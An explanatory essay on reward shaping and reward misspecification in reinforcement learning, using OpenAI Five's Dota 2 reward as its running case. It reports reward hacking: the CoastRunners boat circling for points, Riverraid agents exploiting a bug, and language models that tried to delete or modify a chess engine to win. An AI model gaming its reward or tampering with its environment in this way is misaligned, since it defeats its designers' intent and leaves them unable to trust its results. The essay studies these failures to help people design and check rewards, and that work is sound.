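Adding a constant to the potential does not change the best policy, but it changes the reward at every step. Müller and Kudenko worked out which constant helps an agent learn. In Q-learning, the agent starts with an initial estimate Q₀ for every action. It tends to repeat actions that turn out better than their estimate and avoid those that turn out worse. With useful shaping, moves that raise the potential should therefore turn out better than Q₀, and other moves worse.

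To raise every ordinary reward by b, the designer adds −b/(1 − γ) to the potential of every state except the end. If the task itself pays r at each ordinary step, Müller and Kudenko recommend

b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

In a test of the formula, an agent on a grid earned 1 point for reaching the goal and nothing before, with γ = 0.95 and initial estimates of −1, 0 and 1. The formula gave shifts of −0.05, 0 and 0.05, respectively. For each initial estimate, only the shift from the formula led to the best policy within 250,000 training steps. The potential already pointed along the shortest route, but changing the shift by a few hundredths of a point could still keep the agent from learning that policy in time.

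The formula was also a useful guide for agents with neural networks. In Mountain Car, a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley and loses 1 point per step. The recommended shift of about 1 gave the best results. In Cart Pole, where the agent earns 1 point for each step it keeps a pole upright, shifts of zero or below helped, and positive shifts ruined performance.

A large shift creates a problem at the end of an episode. When Müller and Kudenko changed the grid task to deduct 1 point per step, the recommended shift gave the other states potentials of about −20. Any ending, including the time limit, then earned a large reward. In some runs the agent learned very quickly, while in others it kept returning to a place where the time limit had once ended an episode.

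### Shaping that changes over time or depends on actions

A potential can change during play without affecting the best policy. If Φ(s, t) is the potential of state s at time t, the added reward is γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t). Each term still cancels, because the formula adds and later subtracts the same value for each state the agent visits. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) credits this extension to Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko in 2012.

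Many newer methods also change the added reward as the agent learns. Bahrpeyma (2026) compares twelve families of such methods in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* and concludes that it is still unclear how quickly a reward can change before learning becomes unstable.

Potentials that depend on actions need more care. Forbes and colleagues recount that researchers found a way to turn any added reward into a potential that depends on state, action and time. Later work showed that this conversion could still change the best policy.

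Forbes and colleagues compared several ways of making an added reward safe in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which an agent rarely scores by chance. They started with a curiosity reward, which the agent receives for reaching unfamiliar situations. This reward helps the agent explore but can also encourage unnecessary risks.

One earlier method gives the curiosity reward as usual, then cancels all of it with a deduction at the end of the episode. Because of discounting, a late deduction has to be larger than the early reward it cancels. In a match of 20,000 steps with γ = 0.9997, cancelling 1 point from the first step would require a deduction of about 400 points on the last. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the deductions grew so large that the agent never scored. Cancelling each reward one step later worked better, but not as well as leaving the curiosity reward uncorrected.

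Another method reduced the curiosity reward to zero by the middle of training. The agent did well at first, then got much worse as the reward disappeared, and never recovered.

The new method, ADOPS, corrects the curiosity reward only when it would change the agent's preferences. The agent keeps separate estimates of future game points and future curiosity rewards. If an action is worse than the current policy in game points but curiosity makes it look at least as good overall, ADOPS lowers the added reward until the action looks worse again. If an action is at least as good in game points but looks worse overall, ADOPS raises the reward. The curiosity rewards an agent collects can therefore depend on its actions, which potential-based shaping doesn't allow. This is compatible with the 1999 theorem because ADOPS uses estimates of the task's rewards.

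All versions of ADOPS scored higher on average than the earlier safe methods over 20 runs each. The best version introduced the corrections gradually, once the agent's estimates had become more reliable, and was the only one to score significantly higher than the uncorrected curiosity reward. The proof that ADOPS preserves the best policies assumes accurate estimates and a learning algorithm that settles on a stable policy. Neither condition holds at the start of training in a long game, when the agent most needs the added reward.

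## Giving up gold now for position later

Heroes who leave their creeps to attack a tower together lose a minute of farming. If the tower falls, they can move and farm more safely in that part of the map for a long time. Whether an agent makes this trade depends on both its discount factor and its reward weights, so we can't tell from its play alone how far ahead it plans.

### Farm or push

The numbers in this example are invented. A team can spend the next minute in one of two ways:

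- Farm: each hero earns 2.4 points over the minute, as much as 300 gold and 300 experience would bring.
- Push: the heroes group up and take a tower. Each earns nothing for a minute, then an extra 0.9 points a minute for ten minutes because the team controls more of the map.

Without discounting, pushing is worth 9 points and farming 2.4. With a horizon of H seconds, a reward that arrives at a steady rate of r points per second between times a and b is worth

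r × H × (e^(−a/H) − e^(−b/H))

Farming brings 0.04 points per second for the first 60 seconds. Pushing brings 0.015 points per second from second 60 to second 660. At a horizon of 180 seconds, this gives:

- farming: 0.04 × 180 × (1 − e^(−60/180)) = 2.04
- pushing: 0.015 × 180 × (e^(−60/180) − e^(−660/180)) = 1.87

The last column of the table adds a direct reward of 2.25 points for each hero when the tower falls at the end of the first minute. This is OpenAI's weight for an outermost tower, given all at once for simplicity.

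| Horizon | Farm | Push, no tower reward | Push, with tower reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 seconds | 1.58 | 0.41 | 1.32 |
| 180 seconds | 2.04 | 1.87 | 3.48 |
| 444 seconds | 2.25 | 4.31 | 6.28 |

Without the tower reward, the agent should farm at the two shorter horizons and push at the longest. The two plans break even at a horizon of about 196 seconds. With the tower reward, they break even at about 84 seconds, so pushing is already better at 180 seconds. OpenAI's time weighting would shrink the later rewards a little, but it wouldn't change which plan is better in any of these cases.

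A higher weight can therefore have the same effect as a longer horizon. Even with a 67-second horizon, a tower reward of 2.9 would be enough to make the agent push, and OpenAI gave 3 points for the second tower in a lane.

If the tower brought no later advantage, an agent with a long horizon and no tower reward would keep farming. An agent with a 180-second horizon and a tower reward of 3 would still push, because 3 points a minute from now are worth 2.15 and farming is worth 2.04. A designer who uses a tower reward instead of a long horizon has to judge in advance which towers are worth taking, and the agent will follow that judgement even when it is wrong.

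### What observers saw in 2018

The agent that beat amateur teams in June 2018 seemed to make this kind of trade. OpenAI reported that it repeatedly gave up its own safe lane to control the enemy's. A team's safe lane is the side lane where its heroes can usually farm at the least risk. This is the bottom lane for the Radiant, the team based in the lower left of the map, and the top lane for the Dire, based in the upper right. The trade moved the fighting to the side of the map that the opponents found harder to defend.

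Professional teams had adopted the same tactic only in the preceding few years. The commentator Blitz said he had learned it from Team Liquid after eight years of play. OpenAI's agent had no human games to copy. In The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2*, Brooke Chan of OpenAI said the agent had learned through self-play to give up vulnerable territory and take some of its opponents'.

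The agent also ended the early farming phase sooner than its opponents. Its heroes ambushed enemies who had ventured too far up a lane, then grouped to take towers before the other team could organise a response. According to OpenAI, giving supports gold early also made the team's damage peak sooner, so it could press its advantage for a fast win.

The agent's last-hitting was much less impressive. Blitz estimated from the test matches that it was about as good as the median Dota player's. OpenAI pointed out that grouping up to attack towers takes time away from farming, and that the agent's choice of objectives nevertheless matched a common professional strategy. OpenAI wrote that this reinforced its belief that the system was "truly optimizing over a long horizon".

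### Foresight or tower rewards?

OpenAI had some grounds for this belief, because rewards had a half-life of five minutes by the end of that training run. A plan that brought rewards several minutes later could therefore raise the agent's return. But the agent also received 2.25 points directly for destroying an outermost tower. With that reward, a horizon of 84 seconds is long enough for the agent to push in the example above, so early attacks on towers are weak evidence that it planned over a five-minute horizon.

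The exchange of safe lanes is somewhat better evidence. The program subtracts the opponents' reward, so when each team takes one of the other's outermost towers, the two rewards cancel. The agent must have expected to gain something else, such as easier fights, more gold or the towers further down the lane. But some of those gains could arrive within a minute or two, and taking the next tower in the lane is also rewarded directly.

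The agent's weak last-hitting could simply be a lack of skill. A hero who leaves the lane to attack a tower gives up gold for position, but one who mistimes a last hit loses the gold and gains no position. OpenAI's 2018 reward weights even gave a bonus for last hits on top of the gold. To show that the agent was sacrificing gold deliberately, the team would have needed to count the last hits the agent missed while in a lane separately from those it gave up by leaving.

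A third possibility is that the agent had learned habits suited to playing copies of itself. *What to pay attention to in the OpenAI Five Benchmark*, a 2018 blog post, suggested that the agent's strange tactics might be better than human ones or overfitted to the strategies it met in self-play. Its wins against human teams and the tactic's popularity among professionals make it less likely that the tactic was purely a quirk of self-play.

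Some of the agent's preferences look like quirks. A Reddit user called nadipity wrote that "our test teams" had noticed it playing differently on the two sides of the map. For example, as the Dire, it put too much priority on the Radiant's outer safe-lane tower. All three outermost towers have the same reward weight, so the weight can't explain why the agent preferred this one, though a direct tower reward could make an agent chase towers that aren't worth the effort. The preference may come from the shape of the map or a habit from self-play.

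Experts also disagreed about how good the agent's strategy was. After it lost at The International in August 2018, the technology site Packt Hub wrote that it lacked a cohesive strategy and missed opportunities to gather and use resources. Mike Cook, a researcher at Falmouth University, criticised its large-scale decisions, though he also saw moments of magic in its play. The agent's strategy had looked far-sighted against amateurs in June, but it may have been too simple for the much stronger professionals it faced in August.

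An experiment could separate the explanations by training agents with and without tower rewards at several horizons, then counting how often each gave up farming to push. OpenAI published no such comparison. For its horizon experiment, it reported how often the agents won but not how they played. The agent it rewarded only for winning learned to coordinate late-game fights, so tower rewards aren't necessary for every kind of teamwork.

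### Predictions from the network's memory

Berner and colleagues also asked whether, in a single attack, the agent plans to take a tower or just deals as much damage as it can over the next few seconds. Each hero's copy of the network contained an LSTM, a layer that carries a memory from one time step to the next. To find out whether the agent was planning, the team trained small additional networks to predict future events from that memory.

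Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, describe the targets used to train a predictor of events such as the fall of a tower. The target is 1 just before the event and shrinks further back in time, with a horizon of two minutes, so it is 0.61 at 60 seconds before the event and 0.08 at five minutes before. When a training segment ended before the event, the predictor's own estimate at the end of the segment served as the target, as with the value function.

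The building predictors took the agent's memory as input, but OpenAI blocked their training signal from reaching the rest of the network. Any information they extracted was therefore in the memory because the agent had stored it while learning to play. The win-probability predictor did send back a very weak signal, so it is slightly less reliable evidence of what the agent learned from play alone.

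#### Towers

Raiman and colleagues tested the predictors on 1,000 self-play games. The predictors could identify coming attacks earlier from the memories of agents with more training, and the team concluded that the agent planned its objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In the paper's abstract, they describe planning "minutes before", which is more than these figures support.

In the first game against OG, the predictors indicated an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to destroy them. By then the predictions also included towers inside the enemy base, which the team attacked 29 seconds later. In the second game, the predictors indicated an attack on a tower at the top of the map. When the heroes reached it 27 seconds later, the predictions also included a tower on the left side of the enemy base. After another 36 seconds, an enemy hero came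 to defend that tower, and the predictors no longer indicated a continued attack.

The predictions also differed between heroes. In several attacks all five heroes had high predictions and all five took part. In others, one or two had low predictions, and the replay showed them busy elsewhere on the map.

Some predictions that a hero would help destroy a tower dropped just before the tower fell. In one attack, all five of OpenAI Five's heroes had nearly destroyed the second tower in the middle lane when a few of OG's heroes arrived to save it. Most of OpenAI Five's heroes chased them far from the tower, and the predictions for those heroes dropped. They would still receive the shared tower reward if the tower fell.

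These results make it unlikely that the agent was choosing each action from the last few seconds alone. Its memory held information about where the team would be a minute later, and that information changed when the opponents responded. But a successful prediction doesn't prove that the agent had a plan. The memory might only record that five heroes are walking together toward a weakened tower, and a predictor could infer from that where they will be. Raiman and colleagues did not report how well a predictor would do with only the visible state of the game, which would have helped to distinguish a plan from a record of the current state.

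The predictors also anticipated events the agent was trying to avoid, estimating when a hero would die and when the opponents would destroy one of its buildings. In one scene against OG, the prediction of a hero's death rose as enemies chased it, then fell as it escaped. The memory clearly held information about the danger, even though the agent did not intend the hero to die. Predictions of the team's own attacks were best about 10,000 versions into a 56,000-version training run, while predictions of the opponents' attacks kept improving to the end.

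A stronger test would be to change the agent's memory directly. If researchers altered the part that indicates an attack on one tower and the heroes then walked toward another, that would be evidence that the agent uses this information to choose its actions. Neither paper reports such an experiment.

Even a real 90-second plan wouldn't settle the argument about the horizon. In the invented example, the tower falls after one minute, but if towers have no reward of their own, the heroes don't recover the lost farming reward until 3 minutes and 40 seconds after they began. An agent that plans 90 seconds ahead can foresee the tower reward but not most of the benefit from controlling the map. But the predictors had a two-minute horizon and gave low values to anything much later, so they were poorly suited to finding longer plans. Their failure to show any is not evidence that the agent had none.

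#### Winning

The win-probability predictor had no discount, so it could in principle predict as far as the end of the match. In the first game against OG, its estimate dropped around the fifth minute, after OpenAI Five unexpectedly lost three heroes in quick succession. The estimate rose to 95% around the eighteenth minute, as OpenAI Five killed three of OG's heroes and gathered in the middle lane. OpenAI Five won 20 minutes later.

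Berner and colleagues then had successive versions of Rerun estimate the probability of winning from a replay of the same game. Version 5,000 was still a weak player, but its estimates already gave some indication of who was ahead. Later versions' estimates came steadily closer to those of the agent that had played the game, even though the two agents had trained separately. They had apparently learned to judge positions in similar ways.

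Judging a position is easier than planning how to reach it. Berner and colleagues note that even inexperienced spectators can use simple rules to estimate who is ahead. A network that tracked only gold, deaths and towers might produce similar estimates. The agent's estimates therefore show that its memory contained information relevant to the result, but they give little evidence of whether it would give up gold to improve its chances of winning.

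### Five heroes in one lane

Grouping up can also be a short-sighted strategy. At one stage of training, the agents came to prefer staying together in one lane and fighting anyone who approached. This earned more reward in the short term but lost the gold and experience available in the other two lanes. Berner and colleagues call this strategy a local minimum, meaning that small changes make it worse even though a very different strategy would be better.

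An individual hero has trouble escaping from this strategy of moving as a group. If it leaves to farm another lane, its four teammates have to fight without it, and it may meet all five opponents alone, because in self-play they are likely to be moving as a group too. The benefits of spreading out become clear only when several heroes do it and have time to turn the extra gold into items.

OpenAI responded by giving each hero a random set of lanes at the start of every training game. A hero was penalized for leaving its lanes until a randomly chosen time in the match, after which it could go anywhere without penalty. The agent's observations included the lane assignments, so it could learn to keep heroes in their assigned lanes without losing the ability to group up later.

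At the 2019 weight, a hero lost 0.15 points for each second outside its assigned lanes. Before the corrections for opponents, time and team-mates, the penalty for 15 seconds equalled the reward for an outermost tower. The penalty for a full minute was 9 points, nearly four times what farming earns in the example above. While the penalty applied, a hero therefore had little reason to join even a good attack in another lane.

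Berner and colleagues later compared training with and without lane assignments. The assignments provided little benefit, and the team concluded that they may not have been necessary. The team doesn't explain whether the agents without assignments avoided the trap or fell into it and later escaped. OpenAI had changed much else since it first noticed the problem, and any of those changes could have made the penalty unnecessary.

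The same formation later helped the agent. OpenAI listed the "5-hero push", in which the whole team attacks a lane together, among the advanced strategies that appeared after the basic ones. To tell a good investment from the trap, an observer would have to know what the five heroes gained from the attack and what they gave up elsewhere.

### How the agent's play changed

The agent's early preference for fighting over farming left it far behind if its opponents avoided fights. Berner and colleagues describe its wins as quick and its losses as slow, and the match lengths they list for its games against strong human teams fit that description. The table groups those games into two periods. A version from before the final training run played the June 2018 matches.

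| Period | Wins | Length of wins | Losses | Length of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June to August 2018 | 7 | 15 to 32 minutes | 5 | 36 to 52 minutes |
| October 2018 to April 2019 | 12 | 17 to 49 minutes | 0 | none |

In the first period, every win was shorter than every loss. The humans surrendered in five of the seven wins, which shortened those games. The opponents also differed in strength, and in one of the losses the audience chose the agent's heroes. Even so, the agent had not yet won a listed game that lasted longer than 32 minutes.

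In October it won two games against Team Lithium, a professional team, each lasting more than 48 minutes. These wins fit the more patient style of the later versions, which still used large group fights to press an advantage. By then OpenAI had also doubled the size of the LSTM, which may have contributed along with the longer horizon and extra training.

The final version of OpenAI Five still played differently from humans. It moved heroes between parts of the map much more often than human players, who usually assign each hero to an area and move them only occasionally. It also attacked with badly wounded heroes when humans would have been cautious. Its reward made health especially valuable when a hero had little left, so its estimated return from those attacks must have been high enough to justify the risk.

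The agent was also quicker to use consumable items and powerful abilities with long recharge times, which human players tend to save for a better opportunity. Discounting gives an agent a reason to prefer a smaller gain now, but human players may also wait too long. Berner and colleagues write that the agent's style is difficult to analyse rigorously and that the shaped reward probably influenced it.

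## Where a higher score does not mean more wins

An agent trained on game statistics can win less often than it should for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy. One is that the reward may give a higher return to a strategy that wins less. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls this misspecification, meaning that the proxy ranks outcomes differently from the true objective. More training then only makes the agent better at the strategy that wins less.

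Learning can also stall even when the reward favours the right strategy. OpenAI Five, for example, kept all five heroes in one lane, although spreading out would have earned more reward in the long run. In such cases the designer has to help the agent explore or estimate returns more accurately, and changing the reward weights may make no difference. A third possibility is that a bug gives the agent rewards the designer never intended.

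Comparing reward with win rate helps to distinguish a misspecified reward from a failure in learning. If reward rises while the win rate stays flat or falls, the reward is probably misspecified. If both fall, as they did when Rerun's heroes began to use Divine Rapier, learning has probably gone wrong. A bug can cause either pattern, so the designer also has to check the code.

### A definition of reward hacking

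Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal definition of when a proxy can lead an agent astray. For Dota 2, let J_win(π) be the probability that policy π beats a fixed set of opponents, and let J_shaped(π) be its expected shaped return. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J_win(π) > J_win(π′) and J_shaped(π) < J_shaped(π′)

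An agent that switches from π to π′ earns more reward and wins less often.

The table gives an invented example with OpenAI's weights for gold and winning. It leaves out discounting, time weighting and all other statistics.

| Strategy | Wins | Average gold lead per hero | Reward for gold | Reward for result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 60% | 300 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Farm | 55% | 500 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

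Pushing wins more often but farming earns a higher total reward, so the two rewards rank the strategies differently and are hackable. Five percentage points of winning probability are worth only 0.5 points, the same as 83 gold per hero, so a small difference in gold can outweigh a better chance of winning. If farming brought a lead of 350 gold instead of 500, its total would be 2.6, and both measures would favour pushing.

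But this agreement no longer holds once a team can mix strategies. Suppose a third, poor strategy wins 40% of matches and puts each hero 200 gold behind, for a total reward of −2.2. Pushing, farming for the smaller lead and the poor strategy rank in that order by both wins and reward. A team that pushes in 85% of its matches and plays the poor strategy in the rest wins 57% and has an expected return of 2.05. It wins more often than the farming team but has a lower expected return.

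Skalse and colleagues proved that this is a general problem. If an agent may choose its actions at random, two rewards can avoid every such conflict only if they put all policies in the same order, or if one of them gives every policy the same return. This remains true when considering only policies that are close to the best, or close to deterministic. Potential-based shaping avoids these conflicts because it keeps all policies in the same order. OpenAI's reward isn't potential-based, so it isn't guaranteed to avoid them.

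Some simplified rewards are safe if the agent has only a finite number of policies. In an example from the same paper, a robot can clean any combination of three equally important rooms. If it is rewarded for cleaning two particular rooms, a worse result never earns more than a better one. But if the reward counts only the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic earns more than one that cleans the other two rooms.

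Skalse and colleagues call the definition of hackability "arguably too strict". A single wrongly ordered pair of policies makes a reward hackable, even if no agent would ever find the harmful policy. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that knowing that a reward is hackable isn't enough to determine whether the policy an agent ends up with is good or bad.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking by how well the agent performs. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition.

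The best possible policy for OpenAI's shaped reward is unknown, so nobody can apply the looser definition exactly. But if the hand-written script is the base policy, OpenAI Five's training shows no sign of reward hacking, since the agent became far stronger than the script. Even so, there could be a policy that earns less shaped reward than OpenAI Five but wins more.

### The 128 zeroed parameters

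OpenAI found its clearest example of a gap between reward and winning by accident, while debugging a failed surgery. A team member replaced 128 of the network's learned parameters with zeros. The altered agent won about 55% of its games against the unaltered one, but its shaped reward stayed about the same.

The parameters were left over from OpenAI's brief experiment with random team spirit. The network looked up the current team spirit value in a table with four entries, each a list of 128 numbers, and added those numbers to its observations. When OpenAI ended the experiment, its surgery tools couldn't easily remove parameters, so the network kept reading the same entry in every game. The 128 numbers no longer carried any information and only added a fixed amount to the next layer's outputs, which that layer's own parameters could have done.

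Training kept adjusting these numbers but never moved them to zero. Berner and colleagues believe the optimiser couldn't find this improvement because it hardly changed the shaped reward. PPO trains the agent to increase reward, so it doesn't reinforce a change that brings more wins but no more reward.

This explanation is plausible, but the reward for winning complicates it. Against the unaltered agent, a 55% win rate is worth 0.55 × 5 − 0.45 × 5 = 0.5 points per hero. If the total reward was equal, the altered agent must have earned about 0.5 points less from gold, health and other statistics. Alternatively, the difference may have been too small to notice beside everything else a hero earns in a match. Discounting would have made it even smaller. With an 840-second horizon, 0.5 points at the end of a 45-minute match are worth 0.02 at the start.

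The finding shows that training on a shaped reward can miss an improvement in winning if the improvement doesn't raise the reward. This isn't reward hacking by the strict definition, which requires one policy to earn more reward but win less often than the other. The two agents here were roughly tied on reward.

Berner and colleagues could not explain why zero was special. A random change to a trained network should almost always make it play worse, and the changes they made to the same parameters in other directions always did. They also don't report how many games the 55% win rate is based on. It would take about 400 games to distinguish 55% from 50% with reasonable confidence.

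The gain was also modest. A 55% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 1.2 TrueSkill points, which is smaller than the roughly 2-point difference between training runs with identical settings. The team could have tested the explanation by continuing training with a larger reward for winning and checking whether the parameters moved toward zero, but the paper reports no such test.

### The level-25 bug

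The large penalty for reaching level 25, a bug that OpenAI disclosed in June 2018, was a more obvious error. The agent trained with it still won all its games against three teams: OpenAI employees, Valve employees, and a group of strong players from the audience who had never played as a team. It then won two of its first three games against each of two teams that trained together, an amateur team at the 93rd percentile of Dota 2 players and a semi-professional team at the 99th. OpenAI wrote that it is "possible to beat good humans while still hiding serious bugs".

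OpenAI's agent played well despite powerful training on a reward that contained a large mistake. Designers may therefore have more room for error than a common worry in AI safety suggests. The worry is that goals are brittle, so that a small mistake in the reward becomes a large mistake in behaviour once a system optimises hard for it.

This argument is weak. Heroes still earned reward for gold, towers and winning, which may have compensated for the penalty. The penalty may also have applied only rarely, because heroes usually need a long match to reach level 25, and the agent's listed wins in the summer of 2018 took 15 to 32 minutes. If anything, the penalty gave the agent a reason to finish early.

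Nobody measured the bug's effect on its own. The corrected training run did better, but the team had fixed several problems at once, including rare crashes during training, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from removing the penalty.

The type of error also matters. An agent loses little by avoiding a penalty for a rare event. A bonus that it can collect repeatedly is more dangerous because it gives the agent something new to pursue. The level-25 bug is therefore evidence that an agent can succeed despite a mistaken penalty, but we can infer little from it about mistaken bonuses.

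*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes most known cases of agents exploiting a flawed reward as benign but unintended. This is only limited reassurance, because many of the cases come from games and simulations, where a failure couldn't hurt anyone.

### The boat that never finished

A flaw in the reward made an agent play the boat-racing game CoastRunners badly. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that players score by hitting targets along the route and get no points for progress around the course, although most people would take the goal to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. OpenAI had assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race.

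Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets. It drove in a large circle and knocked them over repeatedly, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet its average score was 20% higher than human players'. DeepMind (2020) gives this as an example of shaping that wasn't potential-based and so changed the best policy.

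Like CoastRunners, Dota 2 has rewards that reappear, such as those for creeps and Roshan, but opponents can punish a team that farms them for too long by destroying its towers and then its ancient. OpenAI's reward also subtracts what the opponents gain, so the farming team loses reward well before it loses the match. In CoastRunners, the other boats didn't stop the agent from circling.

The boat also received no reward for finishing. In Dota 2, much of the available reward was for progress toward victory (destroying towers and the ancient) and for the win itself.

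A finishing bonus would have stopped the boat from circling only if it had been large enough. Suppose circling earns 0.3 points a second. With a horizon of 60 seconds, circling forever is worth 0.3 × 60 = 18 points, so a boat close to both the lagoon and the finish line should keep circling unless the bonus is more than 18. With a horizon of ten minutes, the bonus would have to be more than 180. A longer horizon would therefore have strengthened the boat's incentive to circle, even though it strengthened OpenAI Five's incentive to win.

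### Deliberately flawed rewards

We can't tell from single cases like these how often a flawed reward leads to bad behaviour. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied this by deliberately writing nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling cars in traffic, setting restrictions during a pandemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on the flawed rewards, measured their performance on the true ones, and repeated this with networks of very different sizes.

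In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned less true reward. In four of those five, performance dropped suddenly at a certain network size, when the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. The table groups their results by type of flaw.

| Flaw | Example | Cases in which true reward fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 1 of 4 |
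| Wrong quantity | Average speed instead of commuting time | 3 of 4 |
| Too narrow a measurement | Speed only near the place where cars merge | 1 of 1 |

In one of the traffic tasks, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway and was rewarded for the average speed of all the cars. Small networks let the car merge, which slowed the others slightly. Larger networks stopped the car before it could merge, so the many cars already on the motorway kept their speed. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average commuting time because the passengers in the stopped car were stuck.

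Choosing the wrong statistic seems to do more harm than weighting the right one poorly, though nine cases are too few to be sure. OpenAI's reward included winning along with many statistics merely related to it, so it doesn't fit neatly into either group.

True reward can fall during training even when it is positively correlated with the flawed reward. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 episodes for each agent they checked. It was positive in most of the cases where true reward fell, though lower after training than near the start. Similarly, gold and winning may be correlated in ordinary matches but not in matches played by an agent that has trained for months to collect gold.

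Riverraid was the only video game in the study. The player flies a plane over a river and scores points by shooting enemies. True performance did not worsen under either of the game's flawed rewards as the networks grew. One rewarded survival and penalized shooting, while the true measure was the game score. Larger networks shot less but survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints, which also give points. But some agents found a bug that kept the plane still at the start of the level while the simulation kept running, which let them survive without playing.

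The other Riverraid reward penalized jerky movement too little. Using larger networks did not lower the true reward, but training for longer did. The true reward rose at first, then fell while the agent kept improving on the flawed reward. So two rewards that both rise early in a long run may not keep rising together.

Game designers can check whether a higher score means more wins, as OpenAI did by rating new versions of its agent on games won. In traffic or medicine, the true outcome may be hard to observe, so Pan and colleagues tested programs that compare a new policy with a trusted one and flag suspicious differences. Each program performed close to chance on at least one task.

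### Recent evidence from game agents

Experiments since 2025 have found similar gaps between score and winning in smaller games. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid tasks, the naive distance bonus caused a small-scale version of the CoastRunners failure. In Pais's Tribal Village experiment, individual reward raised the score but not the number of wins, the opposite of the result from OpenAI's zeroed parameters.

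Even winning can be a flawed measure. In 2025, Palisade Research asked language models to win at chess against a stronger opponent, and some tried to delete or modify the opponent's chess engine. The models were told to win, so the experiment did not test the effect of training on a win-only reward. But a program that checked only the result would count such a win like any other. OpenAI Five had fewer opportunities for this kind of cheating because it could act only through in-game commands.

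### Testing a reward before training

Most of these flaws became apparent only after someone had trained an agent, which takes a lot of compute in a long game. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check a reward before training. A person who knows the task ranks several records of play, called trajectories, from best to worst. The designer then ranks the same trajectories by their return and compares the two rankings.

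The result is the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that have the same order in the person's ranking and the reward's ranking, and Q is the number that have opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. A value of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means the rankings are exactly reversed.

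In the paper's driving example, a safe trip returns 10, staying parked returns 0, and a crash returns −50. A car that arrives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward therefore ranks this car above a parked one, although most people would rather stay parked than accept a one-in-ten chance of a crash. The reward's ranking matches people's on the other five of the six possible pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

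The table applies the same calculation to four invented Dota 2 matches. It again includes only the rewards for gold and the result, without discounting or time weighting.

| Result | Gold lead per hero | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 1,000 | 11 |
| Loss | 2,000 | 7 |
| Win | 300 | 6.8 |
| Loss | −500 | −8 |

A designer who cares only about winning would treat the two wins as equal and the two losses as equal. Of the four pairs that contain a win and a loss, the reward ranks the win higher in three. The coefficient is therefore (3 − 1)/√(4 × 6) = 0.41. An undiscounted win-only reward would give a coefficient of 1.

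A reward is hackable under the strict definition if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order. The coefficient instead measures how much of the ranking is wrong, so a designer can use it to compare imperfect rewards. Muslimani and colleagues also prove that potential-based shaping does not change the coefficient when all the trajectories have the same distribution of starting states.

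A study tested the coefficient with 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning. The task was a small grid game in which an agent must find food and water and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The participants saw 12 trajectories ranked by a supposed expert, then repeatedly chose between two rewards. A choice counted as successful if agents trained on the chosen reward did better than agents trained on the other.

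| Help given | Successful choices | Workload, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 3.19 |
| Coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| Coefficient and a chart of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

Success and workload both differed statistically significantly between having no help and having either kind of help. Participants with help also finished faster on average, but the researchers did not count that difference as significant. Three of the 11 participants chose correctly every time without help.

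The study may have made the coefficient look more useful than it would be in practice. The researchers ranked the trajectories by how long the agent avoided hunger, not by a human expert's judgment, and used the same measure to decide which reward was better, so the coefficient gave participants much of the answer. An expert would also need time to rank the trajectories and might make mistakes.

Dota 2 might also need more trajectories than the grid game, where coefficients based on 12 trajectories closely matched those based on 1,200, because a Dota 2 match has far more possible situations. Ranking finished matches by their result would be easy and need no expert, but ranking unfinished play would be much harder. An expert might have to decide, for example, whether losing a tower at minute 12 is worse than losing two heroes, and that judgement might be no more reliable than the reward weights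 it was meant to check.

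## Alternatives to hand-set weights

### Rewarding only the win

The simplest way to avoid choosing weights for gold, kills and towers is to reward only the result. OpenAI tried this in two versions of Dota 2. In 2018, it reported that a one-on-one agent rewarded only for winning trained about ten times more slowly than usual and reached a TrueSkill rating of 70, against 90 with a shaped reward. These ratings are for one-on-one games, so they aren't comparable with OpenAI Five's.

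Berner and colleagues later ran a small experiment with five heroes on each side. To their surprise, an agent rewarded only for winning reached a rating of 155. The hand-written script that beats beginners is rated 100 to 105, so the agent would have won almost every game against it. But the agent needed much more play than the shaped baseline to reach 155, which is only about a third of the way from the script's rating to that of the version that beat OG.

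The agent played the opening poorly but had learned to coordinate fights near the end of the match. One would expect this from a reward that arrives only at the end. A fight at minute 40 may decide the match within a minute or two, so the agent soon learns which late fights are worth taking. The effect of a last hit at minute 2 is small, and 40 minutes of other events hide it.

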